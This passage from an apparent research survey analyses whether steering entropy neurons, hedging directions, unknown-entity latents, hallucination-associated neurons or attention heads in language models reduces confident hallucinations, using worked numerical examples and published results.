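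Steering here means holding a neuron's activation above or below its normal value while the model runs. An obvious way to try to reduce confident hallucinations is to raise the activations of neurons that increase the residual stream's norm, so that normalization shrinks the logits and the model becomes less confident.

### Text built from the most likely tokens

Llama-3.1-8B can name Greenland's national animal, the polar bear. But when Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, began the prompt with an instruction to be truthful and accurate, the model answered "Arctic fox". Suppose it gave "Arctic fox" a probability of 80%, and "polar bear" and "musk ox" 10% each (invented figures, treating each answer as one token). If steering doubles the normalization's divisor, the probabilities become 59%, 21% and 21%. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, still outputs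 "Arctic fox".

Longer answers don't change either. Let $z_{t,i}$ be the logit of token $i$ at step $t$, and $s_t$ the factor by which steering enlarges the divisor. Then

$$\arg\max_i \frac{z_{t,i}}{s_t} = \arg\max_i z_{t,i} \qquad \text{for any } s_t > 0$$

so the first token is the same with and without steering. Entropy neurons act after the last attention step, so later positions can't read what steering added. The second step therefore starts from the same text and the same earlier activations, and its top token is also the same. The argument repeats for every token, including the one that ends the answer. (It assumes that the model adds no shift after the division, which is true of Llama models but not of GPT-2.)

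$s_t$ must be positive, but it can vary across tokens and questions. Even a neuron that activated only on false answers would not change any of them under greedy decoding. It would not add a hedge either, because the model writes "I'm not sure" only if the first token of that phrase already ranks first.

The same limit applies to other ways of using the effective null space. For example, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many directions called latents. At layer 25, about 0.4% of the latents pointed noticeably into the null space, and some of these changed the entropy far more than random latents did, apparently through the normalization. Steering along such a latent would also rescale the logits, so greedy text would again stay the same.

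### Sampled text

Many programs sample from the probabilities instead, so steering does change the text they produce. In the Greenland example it helps a little, raising the probability of "polar bear" from 10% to 21%, but the false answer is still nearly three times as likely.

The trouble is that the model treats many questions it gets right in the same way. Suppose it gives its favorite answer 80% and two others 10% each on a large number of questions, and that these probabilities are well calibrated. Sampling then gives the right answer 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of the time. After steering doubles the divisor, this falls to 0.8 × 0.59 + 0.2 × 0.21 = 51%. In general, if the favorite is right with probability $a$ and the other two share the remainder equally, the change in accuracy is

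$$-0.214\,a + 0.107\,(1-a)$$

which is positive only when $a$ is below one third. So flattening helps on such questions only if the model's favorite is right less often than a random pick among the three would be.

The problem is worse with a real vocabulary, because most of its tens of thousands of tokens would make no sense in the sentence. Suppose GPT-2 gives one token 99% and spreads the other 1% evenly over its 50,256 other tokens. Enlarging the divisor by a quarter cuts the top token to 82% and raises the others' total to 18%. Real distributions are less even, and many programs discard the least likely tokens before sampling, but strong steering would still damage the text.

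Steering can also produce more hedges when the model's output is sampled. If the model assigns 98% probability to an answer and 2% to "I'm not sure", doubling the divisor applied to the logits raises the probability of the hedge to 12.5%. But unless the steering differs between right and wrong answers, it adds hedges to both.

### Probabilities that another program uses

Even if steering leaves the text unchanged, it can help by changing the probability shown with it. A user who sees "Arctic fox, 59%" has more reason to check the answer than one who sees "Arctic fox, 80%". If the model is generally overconfident, lower probabilities would also reduce its expected calibration error (ECE), although its false statements would remain. Dividing the logits by a temperature after the model has run would do the same, and doesn't require access to the neurons.

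The probability can matter more if a separate rule uses it to decide whether to show the answer. Suppose a program asks a model 100 questions, each with two plausible answers, and withholds any answer with a probability below 75%. The model gives its answer a probability of 95% on 60 of the questions and gets 50 of them right. It gives its answer 80% on the other 40 and gets 20 right. Without steering, the program shows all 100 answers, including 30 false ones.

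Suppose steering halves all the logits on every question. The 95% answers drop to 81% and the 80% answers drop to 67%, so the program withholds the second group. Alternatively, suppose the neurons respond to an internal sign of error that is present for 70% of the wrong answers in each group and 10% of the right ones. They divide the logits by 3 only when that sign is present, which lowers the affected 95% answers to 73% and the affected 80% answers to 61%.

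| Steering | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Same on every question | 50 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Responds to a sign of error | 63 | 9 | 7 | 21 |

Uniform steering withholds 20 false answers and 20 right ones. Raising the program's threshold from 75% to 90% would have the same result without modifying the model. The ten most confident false answers remain, and uniform steering strong enough to catch them would also withhold every right answer. Steering in response to a sign of error catches seven of those ten. This advantage comes entirely from the sign, because if the neurons responded to 28 randomly chosen questions instead, the program would withhold about 20 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and the answers it showed would be no more accurate than before.

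With more than two possible answers, uniformly rescaling the logits isn't exactly the same as moving the threshold, because it can change which answers the model is more confident in. For example, a model might give its answer to one question 60%, with a single rival at 40%, and its answer to another 62%, with 38 rivals at 1% each. Halving the logits lowers the first answer to 55% and the second to 17%, so the second is no longer the more confident one. Whether this helps depends on which kind of answer is more often wrong, and ordinary temperature scaling has the same effect.

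*Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes an agent that follows such a rule, searching for outside information when the entropy of the model's predictions is high. Hallucinations generally had higher entropy than correct facts, but common misconceptions had low entropy, so the agent skipped searches it needed. Raising entropy everywhere would also trigger more searches for correct facts.

Entropy neurons may even make a rule of this kind worse. Kuleshova and colleagues compared two warning signs on conversational questions about short passages: high entropy and idle induction heads. Of the Qwen3-8B answers that entropy alone flagged, only 8.1% were hallucinations, so withholding them would have discarded about eleven sound answers for every hallucination. They think this probably happens because induction heads activate entropy neurons when the model copies correctly. If so, a rule based on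 entropy might work better with these neurons turned down rather than up. Ablating the neurons and measuring the AUROC again would test this.

### Steering that changes the answer

Real entropy neurons also push individual logits a little, so strong steering can change the top token after all. Suppose that raising a neuron's activation by $a$ adds $a\,d_i$ to the logit of token $i$ before the change in scale. The new gap between two tokens is

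$$z_i' - z_j' = \frac{(z_i - z_j) + a\,(d_i - d_j)}{s}$$

The normalization divisor changes the size of the logit gap between the two tokens but not which token is ahead, so only the neuron's direct effect on the logits can swap their order. If that effect favors the second token by 0.05 logits per unit of activation, raising the activation by 6 is just enough to close a gap of 0.3, while closing a gap of 2 would take an increase of 40.

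As the steering strength $a$ becomes extreme, the direct push $a\,d_i$ becomes much larger than $z_i$, and the token ranking approaches that of the $d_i$ alone. The $d_i$ come from the neuron's output weights and are the same for every prompt, so the model would give the same token whatever the question. This holds even though the $d_i$ are nearly equal in an entropy neuron, because greedy decoding picks the largest however small its lead.

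The best available evidence comes from Tighidet and colleagues, who wrote prompts that contradict what a model had learned. For each fact, they chose three false completions to which the model assigned very low probability. They generated answers with greedy decoding and sorted them into three groups: copied from the prompt, learned in training, or neither. Then they fixed the entropy neurons at different values and counted how many answers moved to another group. The table gives this count as a percentage of prompts. The low and high values are three standard deviations below and above the average, limited to the range each neuron reached on these prompts.

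| Value imposed | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Phi-1.5 | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Low | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 11.1 | 0.9 |
| High | 7.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 99.5 |

At the average value, at least 99% of the answers stay in the same group, close to the 100% that pure rescaling would give. The counts are a lower bound on changed answers, since a switch from one unrelated word to another stays within "neither". So the first row supports the ranking argument as a good approximation. The 99.5% for Llama-3-8B shows where the approximation breaks down. Setting about ten neurons to high values at the same time changes nearly every answer, which rescaling alone can't do. (GPT-2 has one result that is harder to explain: fixing the neurons at their most common value changed 93.8% of the answers, although the average and the median changed almost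 none.)

The difference between low and high values probably comes from the activation functions. In GPT-2, Pythia and Phi, a neuron's activation can't fall far below zero, so the low setting is mild. In Mistral and Llama, activations can be strongly negative, and a large negative value increases the norm of the residual stream just as a large positive one does.

None of these changes is evidence of more truthful answers. Ablation shifted answers towards the prompt, whose statements were false by design. Among Llama-3-8B's answers that had matched neither source, 3.1% changed to the answer the model had learned, and twice as many changed to the false statement. In GPT-2, 6.2% of the learned answers changed to an answer that matched neither source, compared with 2.6% when random sets of neurons were ablated. If active entropy neurons hold back copying, turning them up could protect a model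 from false statements in its prompt. It could also stop a model from using a retrieved document that corrects an outdated memory, so the right direction for steering would depend on which source is correct.

Token frequency neurons can change the top token more easily, because they affect common and rare tokens differently. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" 55% and "Canberra" 45% as the capital of Australia, and "Sydney" is ten times as common in text. A push away from common tokens with an α of −0.1 multiplies the odds of "Canberra" by 10^0.1, or 1.26, just enough to put it first at 51%. This would correct false answers that the model prefers because they are common. But it would also replace a correct common answer with a rarer false one when the margin was as small, and correcting a false answer with a probability of 95% would take a much stronger push. No experiment has measured whether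 the push corrects answers more often than it introduces errors.

### What the neurons would have to detect

The benefit in the withholding example depended entirely on a sign of error. A neuron can selectively lower confidence on false answers only if its input differs between false and true ones. The best-understood input to entropy neurons is the copying signal that Stolfo and colleagues traced to induction heads in GPT-2 Small, but a model can be copying whether its answer is true or false.

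The most difficult cases are false answers that the model gives with high token-level confidence although it knows the right answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such cases in base and post-trained versions of Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and in Gemma-2-27B. They counted a model as knowing an answer if it was right in all six attempts, one greedy and five sampled. They then asked the same question after an introduction written in a child's voice, or after a story about two students that contained deliberate typos, and kept the questions that the model now got wrong.

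The study measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, the threshold was the value that best separated wrong answers from right ones, using equal numbers of both. Between 10% and 40% of hallucinations still fell on the "certain" side. About 20% of Mistral-7B's hallucinations had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more, and about 20% of the post-trained version's had 0.9 or more. Gemma-2-27B did no better than Gemma-2-9B.

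These errors recurred across the two introductions more often than chance would predict. For Mistral-7B on trivia questions, with confidence measured by token probability, 28% of the confident hallucinations found under either introduction appeared under both, compared with 5% for random sets of its hallucinations. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) describes related false answers that models give with high confidence and keep giving after being shown evidence against them.

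The percentages refer to errors on questions that the model could answer, and such errors are a small part of its output. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues repeated the test with more natural prompts and found that 9 to 43% of these errors were confident. For base Mistral-7B, measured by token probability, the model made confident errors on roughly 1% of the trivia questions it could answer and 4% of the questions taken from Google searches that it could answer. A threshold of 0.5 is also a weak standard for certainty. But confident errors are the ones that a rule based on probability is least able to catch, and in both studies such rules missed many of them. Uniform steering wouldn't help, because it also lowers the probabilities of right answers that are equally confident.

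Evidence suggests that a model's internal activations indicate errors better than its own probabilities do. The *HACK* study also tested linear probes on layer 15 activations. On the confident errors, the probes did better than rules based on certainty or special prompts, and their performance dropped much less. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.914 for layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B on questions about common misconceptions. On the same questions, a score based on how much a model's sampled answers differ internally reached 0.433, which is below chance.

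It is less clear how that information is organized. *H-Neurons* (2025) reports that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict whether it will hallucinate. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) objects that the earlier work never checked whether different datasets pick out the same neurons. In *NeuroActiSep* (2026), randomly chosen neurons predicted hallucinations about as well as carefully selected ones once the sets were large enough, so the information is probably spread widely. Because an entropy neuron's input weights combine all the entries of the residual stream, it could still respond to a widely spread signal as long as the signal lies along a consistent direction.

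Timing is a bigger problem, because Simhi and colleagues trained their steering and detection methods on activations from the last token of the answer, when the model had already written it. An entropy neuron that lowers the probability of "Arctic" has to act one step before "Arctic" appears. Some information is available that early. *NeuroActiSep* used the last token of the prompt, and so did *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), which studied medical questions and found that the best layers for detection were between 10 and 17 in four models. But a signal from before the answer may mostly reflect how hard the question is. Difficulty would be a poor guide to the errors Simhi and colleagues studied, because the models had answered those questions correctly six times in a row.

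Researchers could train a probe to estimate the chance of error and set the neurons' activations from that estimate instead of from their usual inputs. Greedy decoding would still produce the same text. A rule for withholding answers would improve, but it could use the probe's estimate directly.

Steering other neurons can change what a model writes. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025), steering three neurons made the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B decline to answer 52% of a set of ambiguous questions that it would otherwise have answered. Steering 100 neurons raised this to 58%. Abstaining on ambiguous questions isn't the same as avoiding false answers, but rescaling the logits couldn't have replaced these answers with abstentions under greedy decoding.

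## Which other internal interventions reduce confident hallucinations?

Entropy neurons act at the end of the network, so steering them barely changes text produced by greedy decoding. A change in an earlier layer passes through later layers, which can turn it into a hedge, a refusal or a different answer. Researchers have tried intervening on directions in the residual stream, neurons throughout the network and attention heads. The best-measured attempt reduced unhedged false answers by about 30%, and a little under half of that reduction came from false answers that the models still gave but now hedged.

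### Steering a model to hedge when its answers are unstable

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*. They judged confidence by an answer's wording, so a confident hallucination in their study is a false answer with little or no hedging.

Their method compares two scores for each question. The first is semantic entropy, which they calculate from ten sampled answers grouped by meaning. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B which famous piece of music comes from the opera *The Tsar Sultan*, the ten answers all differed in meaning, and only one named "Flight of the Bumblebee". The entropy was therefore ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples.

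The second score measures how much doubt the wording expresses. It is one minus the probability that a listener would assign to the claim after hearing the answer. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" expresses more doubt than "Bournemouth". To estimate it, the researchers had Llama-3.1-70B rate how decisive each answer sounded, then averaged the ratings over the sampled answers.

To find a direction for hedging, they told each model to hedge whenever it was unsure and sorted the questions by the doubt in the replies. They then took the questions with the most and the least doubt and compared the model's activations at the last token of the question. With $h^{(l)}$ for the residual stream at layer $l$, the direction is

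$$r^{(l)} = \frac{\bar h^{(l)}_{\text{hedged}} - \bar h^{(l)}_{\text{unhedged}}}{\lVert \bar h^{(l)}_{\text{hedged}} - \bar h^{(l)}_{\text{unhedged}}\rVert}$$

where the bars are averages over questions. The two groups of activations separated clearly from the middle layers onwards. In those layers, directions from three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA) were also similar to each other. Adding the direction at every token made the models hedge more, and subtracting it made them hedge less. Qwen2.5-7B responded less than the others, which the researchers attribute to its longer activation vectors, since a push of fixed length changes a long vector less.

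Always adding the direction would make a model hedge on everything. Ji and colleagues therefore set the strength separately for each question $x$, from the gap between its semantic entropy SU (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) and the doubt in its wording VU:

$$h^{(l)} \leftarrow h^{(l)} + \alpha(x)\,r^{(l)}, \qquad \alpha(x) = \min\bigl(\max(\mathrm{SU}(x) - \mathrm{VU}(x),\,0),\ \alpha_{\max}\bigr)$$

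If a question has a rescaled entropy of 0.8 and the answers express a doubt of 0.1, the strength is 0.7, or the maximum if that is lower. If the answers already express a doubt of 0.9, the strength is zero, so the method never removes hedging. It runs only when a simple classifier, given the same two scores, predicts that the answer is false.

### Fewer false answers, or more hedges?

The table gives results as percentages of questions, averaged over the three question sets. Subtracting unhedged false answers from all false answers gives the hedged ones. Before steering, hedged false answers were rare enough that Ji and colleagues counted every false answer as confident.

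| Model | False answers before | False and unhedged after | False but hedged after | Right answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4 | 22.3 | 3.4 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9 | 29.1 | 6.3 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 34.6 | 8.5 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7 | 23.5 | 3.5 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

Unhedged false answers fell by 21 to 38%, or 30% on average. The average reduction is 16% if hedged false answers are also counted. In Qwen2.5-7B, unhedged false answers fell by 13.5 percentage points, but 8.5 points of that drop came from answers that were still false but now hedged.

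The part of the improvement that comes from hedging is useful to readers who take hedges seriously, but less useful when another program extracts the answer and ignores the words around it.

Steering reduced false answers almost entirely by replacing them with refusals rather than right answers. The share of right answers also fell in all twelve combinations of model and question set, by 0.2 to 3 points. Still, the refusals removed false answers far more selectively than chance. Mistral-7B lost 11.5 points of false answers and 1.9 points of right ones, a ratio of about six to one. It originally gave about as many right answers as false ones, so refusing at random would have removed both about equally. In all four models, the ratio of false to right answers lost was about five times what random refusal would give.

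The effect on the answers users see is smaller. Among the questions Llama-3.1-8B still answered, the share of correct answers rose from 60% to 64%. For the other models, it rose by 2 to 6 percentage points.

Some right answers are lost because the entropy score is noisy. The method can treat sampled answers as having different meanings when they agree on the main fact but add different details. The grading is also imperfect. One question asked what "fission" means, and the answer key listed only "Split" and the titles of works with that name, so the grader marked a good definition wrong.

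In a control experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Ji and colleagues tested how much the hedging direction itself contributes by replacing it with random vectors and keeping the strengths and the classifier the same.

| Questions | Unhedged false answers before | With random vectors | With the hedging direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3% | 20.1% | 19.0% |
| NQ-Open | 40.2% | 35.2% | 26.2% |
| PopQA | 33.7% | 28.8% | 21.6% |

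On NQ-Open and PopQA, the hedging direction did more than twice as well as the random vectors. On TriviaQA, the random vectors achieved about three quarters of the hedging direction's reduction, so little of the improvement there is specific to hedging. The random vectors hardly changed how much doubt the false answers expressed, and it isn't clear why they helped.

Sampling ten answers to every question also takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained linear probes to predict both scores from the last token of the question. With these predictions, unhedged false answers in Llama-3.1-8B fell only to 22.3% on TriviaQA, 28.5% on NQ-Open and 29.7% on PopQA. On PopQA, the average doubt in right answers also rose to 0.39, compared with 0.20 when the scores came from real samples. The probes keep most of the benefit of sampling on NQ-Open but lose most of it on TriviaQA and PopQA.

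The method can't correct errors that a model repeats in every sample, because their semantic entropy is zero and the formula then sets the steering strength to zero. For example, when asked what a third divided by a half is, Llama-3.1-8B treated "a third" as 3 and answered 6 instead of two thirds, and its ten samples all fell into one group. Such consistent errors include many of the confident errors that Simhi and colleagues found on questions that a model could answer correctly under another prompt.

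### Features that decide whether to answer

Ji and colleagues derived their direction from the wording of answers. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) instead looked for the part of the model that distinguishes what it has learned from what it hasn't. They studied Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B.

They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked each base model about their attributes, such as a film's release year. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They left out the rest.

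The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into thousands of latents, and recorded which latents were active at the last token of each name. A latent's separation score for unknown entities is

$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

where each $f$ is the fraction of entities of that kind on which the latent is active. A latent that was active on 75% of unknown entities and 10% of known ones would score 0.65. To find general latents, they ranked each one by its worst score across the four types of entity, and they excluded any that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

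The best latents were in the middle layers, with scores in Gemma 2 2B peaking around layer 9 of 26. One latent was active on "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the nonexistent "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". These latents respond to names, so they can identify an unfamiliar subject before the model begins to answer.

Next, the researchers used the directions from the base model to steer the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities. Without steering, the chat model refused some of these questions. Adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals to nearly 100% for every entity type, while adding the known-entity direction lowered them slightly. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

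The push was about twice the length of the residual stream in those layers, whereas the steering in the main experiments on Gemma 3 27B was at most 15% of the residual stream's length. A push this strong shows what the direction can do, but not necessarily what it does in normal use.

A further test is more informative about normal use because it removes the direction instead of adding to it. Ferrando and colleagues edited every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream so that it could no longer write along the unknown-entity direction $d$, a row vector of length 1:

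$$W' = W - W d^{\top} d$$

The edited model refused much less often, which suggests that the chat model uses this direction when it declines a question. The sparse autoencoders were trained only on the base model, so pre-training probably created the direction, and later training connected it to refusals.

The latents also affect recall. In Gemma 2 2B, attention heads in layers 18 and 20 move facts from the last token of a name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced that attention even for known names. Steering can therefore make a fact harder to retrieve as well as trigger a refusal.

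Steering can also make the model refuse questions about known subjects. In one example, the steered model refused a question about a famous basketball player. The main refusal test covered only unknown entities, so it doesn't measure how many correct answers are lost. The separation score allows a rough estimate. If a program steered only when the example latent above was active, and steering always caused a refusal, the model would decline 75% of questions about unknown entities and 10% of those about known ones. If the program steered on every question, the model would decline nearly all of both.

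Ferrando and colleagues also asked the models directly whether they knew a name. The models leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown names. Steering with the unknown-entity direction weakened that preference on known names, and steering with the known-entity direction strengthened it slightly on unknown ones. Both directions therefore influence stated confidence somewhat, but less than they influence refusals.

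In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a similar mechanism in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names that suppress them. The model answered that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declined to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers altered these features, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

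On this account, a hallucination can occur when a name is familiar but the particular fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. A feature that recognizes only names can't prevent this error. These results come from case studies of single prompts, so they don't show how many hallucinations have this cause.

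Familiarity is probably not the only influence on whether a model answers. In their study of abstention, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues argue that models also use their internal confidence in an answer to decide whether to give it. This could help explain why the Qwen2.5 models studied by Ghosh and colleagues often passed on questions while reporting a confidence of 90 or more. The decision to pass may use information that the reported number doesn't reflect.

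Ferrando and colleagues found a signal closer to confidence in a particular answer. In the chat version of the older Gemma 2B, a latent in layer 13 of 18 was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, and it separated the two with an AUROC of 0.73. On ordinary text, it responded to phrases such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation". The latent can be read before the answer begins, early enough to trigger an intervention, but the researchers used it only to predict errors.

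### Neurons that predict hallucinations

*H-Neurons* searched for single neurons instead of directions, in six post-trained models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of many TriviaQA questions and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then measured how much each MLP neuron contributed at the tokens containing the answer. The contribution of neuron $j$ is the length of the vector it adds, relative to the length of the whole MLP's output:

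$$c_j = \frac{\lVert h_j \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

A classifier learned to predict false answers from these contributions, under a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero. The study associates hallucination with the neurons whose weights remained positive.

These neurons are rare. Llama-3.1-8B has about nine among its 459,000 neurons (0.02 per thousand), and Mistral-7B has about 160. The researchers tested the classifiers on equal numbers of true and false answers, so guessing would score 50%. The accuracies below are in percent.

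| Model | TriviaQA, selected neurons | TriviaQA, random neurons | Invented subjects, selected neurons | Invented subjects, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 | 61.7 | 91.1 | 80.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 | 65.2 | 95.9 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 | 56.1 | 43.1 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 68.4 | 96.7 | 69.6 |

The selected neurons clearly carry information about false answers to trivia questions. The results are less consistent for invented subjects, such as a medicine with a made-up name. In Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier did worse than guessing, and in Mistral-7B, randomly chosen neurons did nearly as well as the selected ones.

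The researchers multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Turning the neurons up generally made the models more compliant: they more often accepted false premises (such as the idea that cats have feathers), adopted false claims from the prompt, gave up right answers when a user objected, and followed harmful instructions. Turning the neurons down generally had the opposite effect. The researchers call this pattern "over-compliance" and argue that many hallucinations come from a tendency to supply an answer whatever the request.

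The average effect was small. The compliance rate rose with an average slope of about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of scaling, switching the neurons off completely would lower compliance by only two or three points on average. Some curves went up and down instead of rising steadily.

None of the four tests measures false answers to ordinary factual questions, so the size of any reduction in hallucination is unknown. The false-premise test comes closest, since a model that describes a cat's feathers is making something up. Lower compliance would hurt when the prompt is right and the model's memory is wrong, as with entropy neurons that hold back copying. The researchers write that simply turning the neurons up or down is not enough for effective control, and that reducing hallucinations has to be balanced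 against helpfulness.

They also tested whether post-training creates these neurons. Classifiers trained on the post-trained models still separated true from false answers better than chance in all six base models. The neurons' weights had changed less during post-training than those of most other neurons, especially in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. This weight comparison is fuller than Du and colleagues' comparison for entropy neurons because it includes input weights and uses other neurons as a baseline. It doesn't measure how active the neurons are after post-training.

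*H-Neurons* does not report testing whether any of these neurons are also entropy neurons. The selection method could have picked some, because it measures the length of a neuron's output and ignores its direction. An entropy neuron that writes a long vector into the effective null space would therefore count as making a large contribution. If that neuron were more active on false answers, the classifier could give it a positive weight.

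But the changes in behavior can't come mainly from rescaled logits. The researchers used greedy decoding for false premises and misleading prompts, so rescaling alone wouldn't have changed those replies. The neurons that changed them must affect the ranking of tokens, either directly or through later layers.

### Attention heads behind confident errors

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, tested an intervention on attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They used only four-option multiple-choice questions and took the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence, so their results concern token-level confidence.

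The researchers sorted up to 40 questions into four groups by whether the model was right and whether its confidence was at least 50%. For each group, they attached a gate between 0 and 1 to every head's output and trained the gates to reproduce the model's own answers. They trained one version with a penalty that closed gates wherever possible, and another with a penalty that kept them open. If a head's gate stayed at 0.5 or higher in both versions, they concluded that the head supports that group's answers.

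They then listed the heads that support confident wrong answers and the heads that don't support confident right ones. They kept the highest-scoring heads on this list, ten in Llama-3.1-8B and eight in each of the other models, and switched them off for every question. They chose these numbers to minimize ECE while losing at most 1% in accuracy.

The table compares the Llama-3.1-8B result with that of temperature scaling. Temperature scaling doesn't change which option ranks first, so it has the same accuracy as the original model.

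| Questions | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, heads off | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.1% | 61.2% | 0.057 | 0.049 |
| MedMCQA | 57.5% | 57.7% | 0.056 | 0.037 |
| OpenBookQA | 68.3% | 67.0% | 0.062 | 0.052 |
| MedQA | 73.6% | 73.1% | 0.120 | 0.096 |
| SciQ | 87.9% | 90.2% | 0.035 | 0.033 |

ECE was lower with the heads off in every row, by 0.002 to 0.024, which is a small improvement over a method that fits one number and takes half a second. The changes in accuracy are hard to distinguish from noise. On MMLU, accuracy with the heads off varied between runs with a standard deviation of 6 points. On SciQ, the paper reports accuracies of 87.9% and 89.2% for Llama-3.1-8B under two methods that only rescale the model's output, which should not affect accuracy.

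Ren and colleagues also measured ECE separately for wrong answers with high confidence and right answers with low confidence. Accuracy in the first group is zero, so its ECE equals the average confidence, which fell on all five question sets. In the second group, the ECE fell by more, about 0.10 on MMLU, which means the model's confidence in these answers rose.

A single temperature can't easily move the two groups in opposite directions, so this might be evidence of a more selective effect. A simpler possible explanation is regression to the mean. If the groups were chosen by the original model's confidence, almost any disturbance would tend to lower the high scores and raise the low ones, because answers picked for extreme scores usually score closer to the average the second time. Testing a separate group of confident right answers would help distinguish the two explanations. If their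 confidence also fell, the heads would have little to do with errors specifically.

The controls also leave open whether the choice of heads matters. Switching off only the heads that support confident errors cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Those heads evidently also support right answers, so they aren't a separate circuit for being wrong. Switching off a random set of heads lowered accuracy to 21%. That set was probably larger than the final set of ten, because removing ten of the model's 1,024 heads at random would rarely do so much damage. Comparing the ten selected heads with many random sets of ten would show whether the selection makes a difference.

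The paper doesn't report how many confident errors became right answers. It also doesn't test open-ended questions, where a model could invent a name or decline to answer. It therefore provides evidence of a modest improvement in calibration on multiple-choice questions, but little evidence about hallucination in the usual sense.

### What determines whether the text changes

Suppose a model's false answer to a question would begin with "Arctic", with a logit of 6, and its refusal would begin with "I", with a logit of 3. An entropy neuron that rescales the logits would leave "Arctic" ahead. A steering vector added in a middle layer can change the order, because later attention heads and MLPs can respond to it by raising one logit and lowering the other. If "Arctic" falls by 2 and "I" rises by 2, the logits become 4 and 5, so the model begins a refusal and every later token is conditioned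 on that opening.

Attention can also carry the effect of an intervention in an earlier layer to later tokens, so intervening on the question's tokens can still affect the end of the answer. Attention can't carry changes to the last MLP's output this way.

The measured effects match this difference. Ji and colleagues measured hallucination in answers sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. At that temperature, a token that leads its only rival by 2 logits has a probability of almost 100%, and doubling the divisor would leave it above 99.99%. Rescaling in the last layer could therefore hardly have produced the 4 to 13 point increase in refusals that they observed.

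| Intervention | Location | Strength set for each question? | Change in what the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy neurons | Last MLP | Could be | Almost none under greedy decoding |
| Hedging direction | Residual stream, middle to last layers | Yes | More hedges and refusals |
| Unknown-entity direction | Residual stream, middle layers | No | More refusals |
| Hallucination-associated neurons | MLPs across the network | No | Less acceptance of false premises and claims |
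| Attention heads | 8 or 10 heads, selected from all layers | No | Some different answer letters |

An entropy neuron that only rescales the logits can't remove false answers from greedy text, or correct ones. An intervention in an earlier layer can remove both, so its value depends on how well it targets the false answers. Of the four interventions in earlier layers, only steering along the hedging direction adjusts to the question. The model needs this direction to express doubt, but the scores that determine which answers to doubt come from outside the steered component, either from ten sampled answers or from a probe trained to predict them.

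As with Miao and Ungar's steering of stated scores, a program could use the underlying estimate directly, here by withholding the answer when semantic entropy is high. Steering therefore has no obvious advantage over this simple rule for refusals, and Ji and colleagues' main results don't compare the two. Steering is more useful for hedged answers, because the model can express doubt about a particular claim within a sentence, which a rule that shows or hides whole answers can't do.
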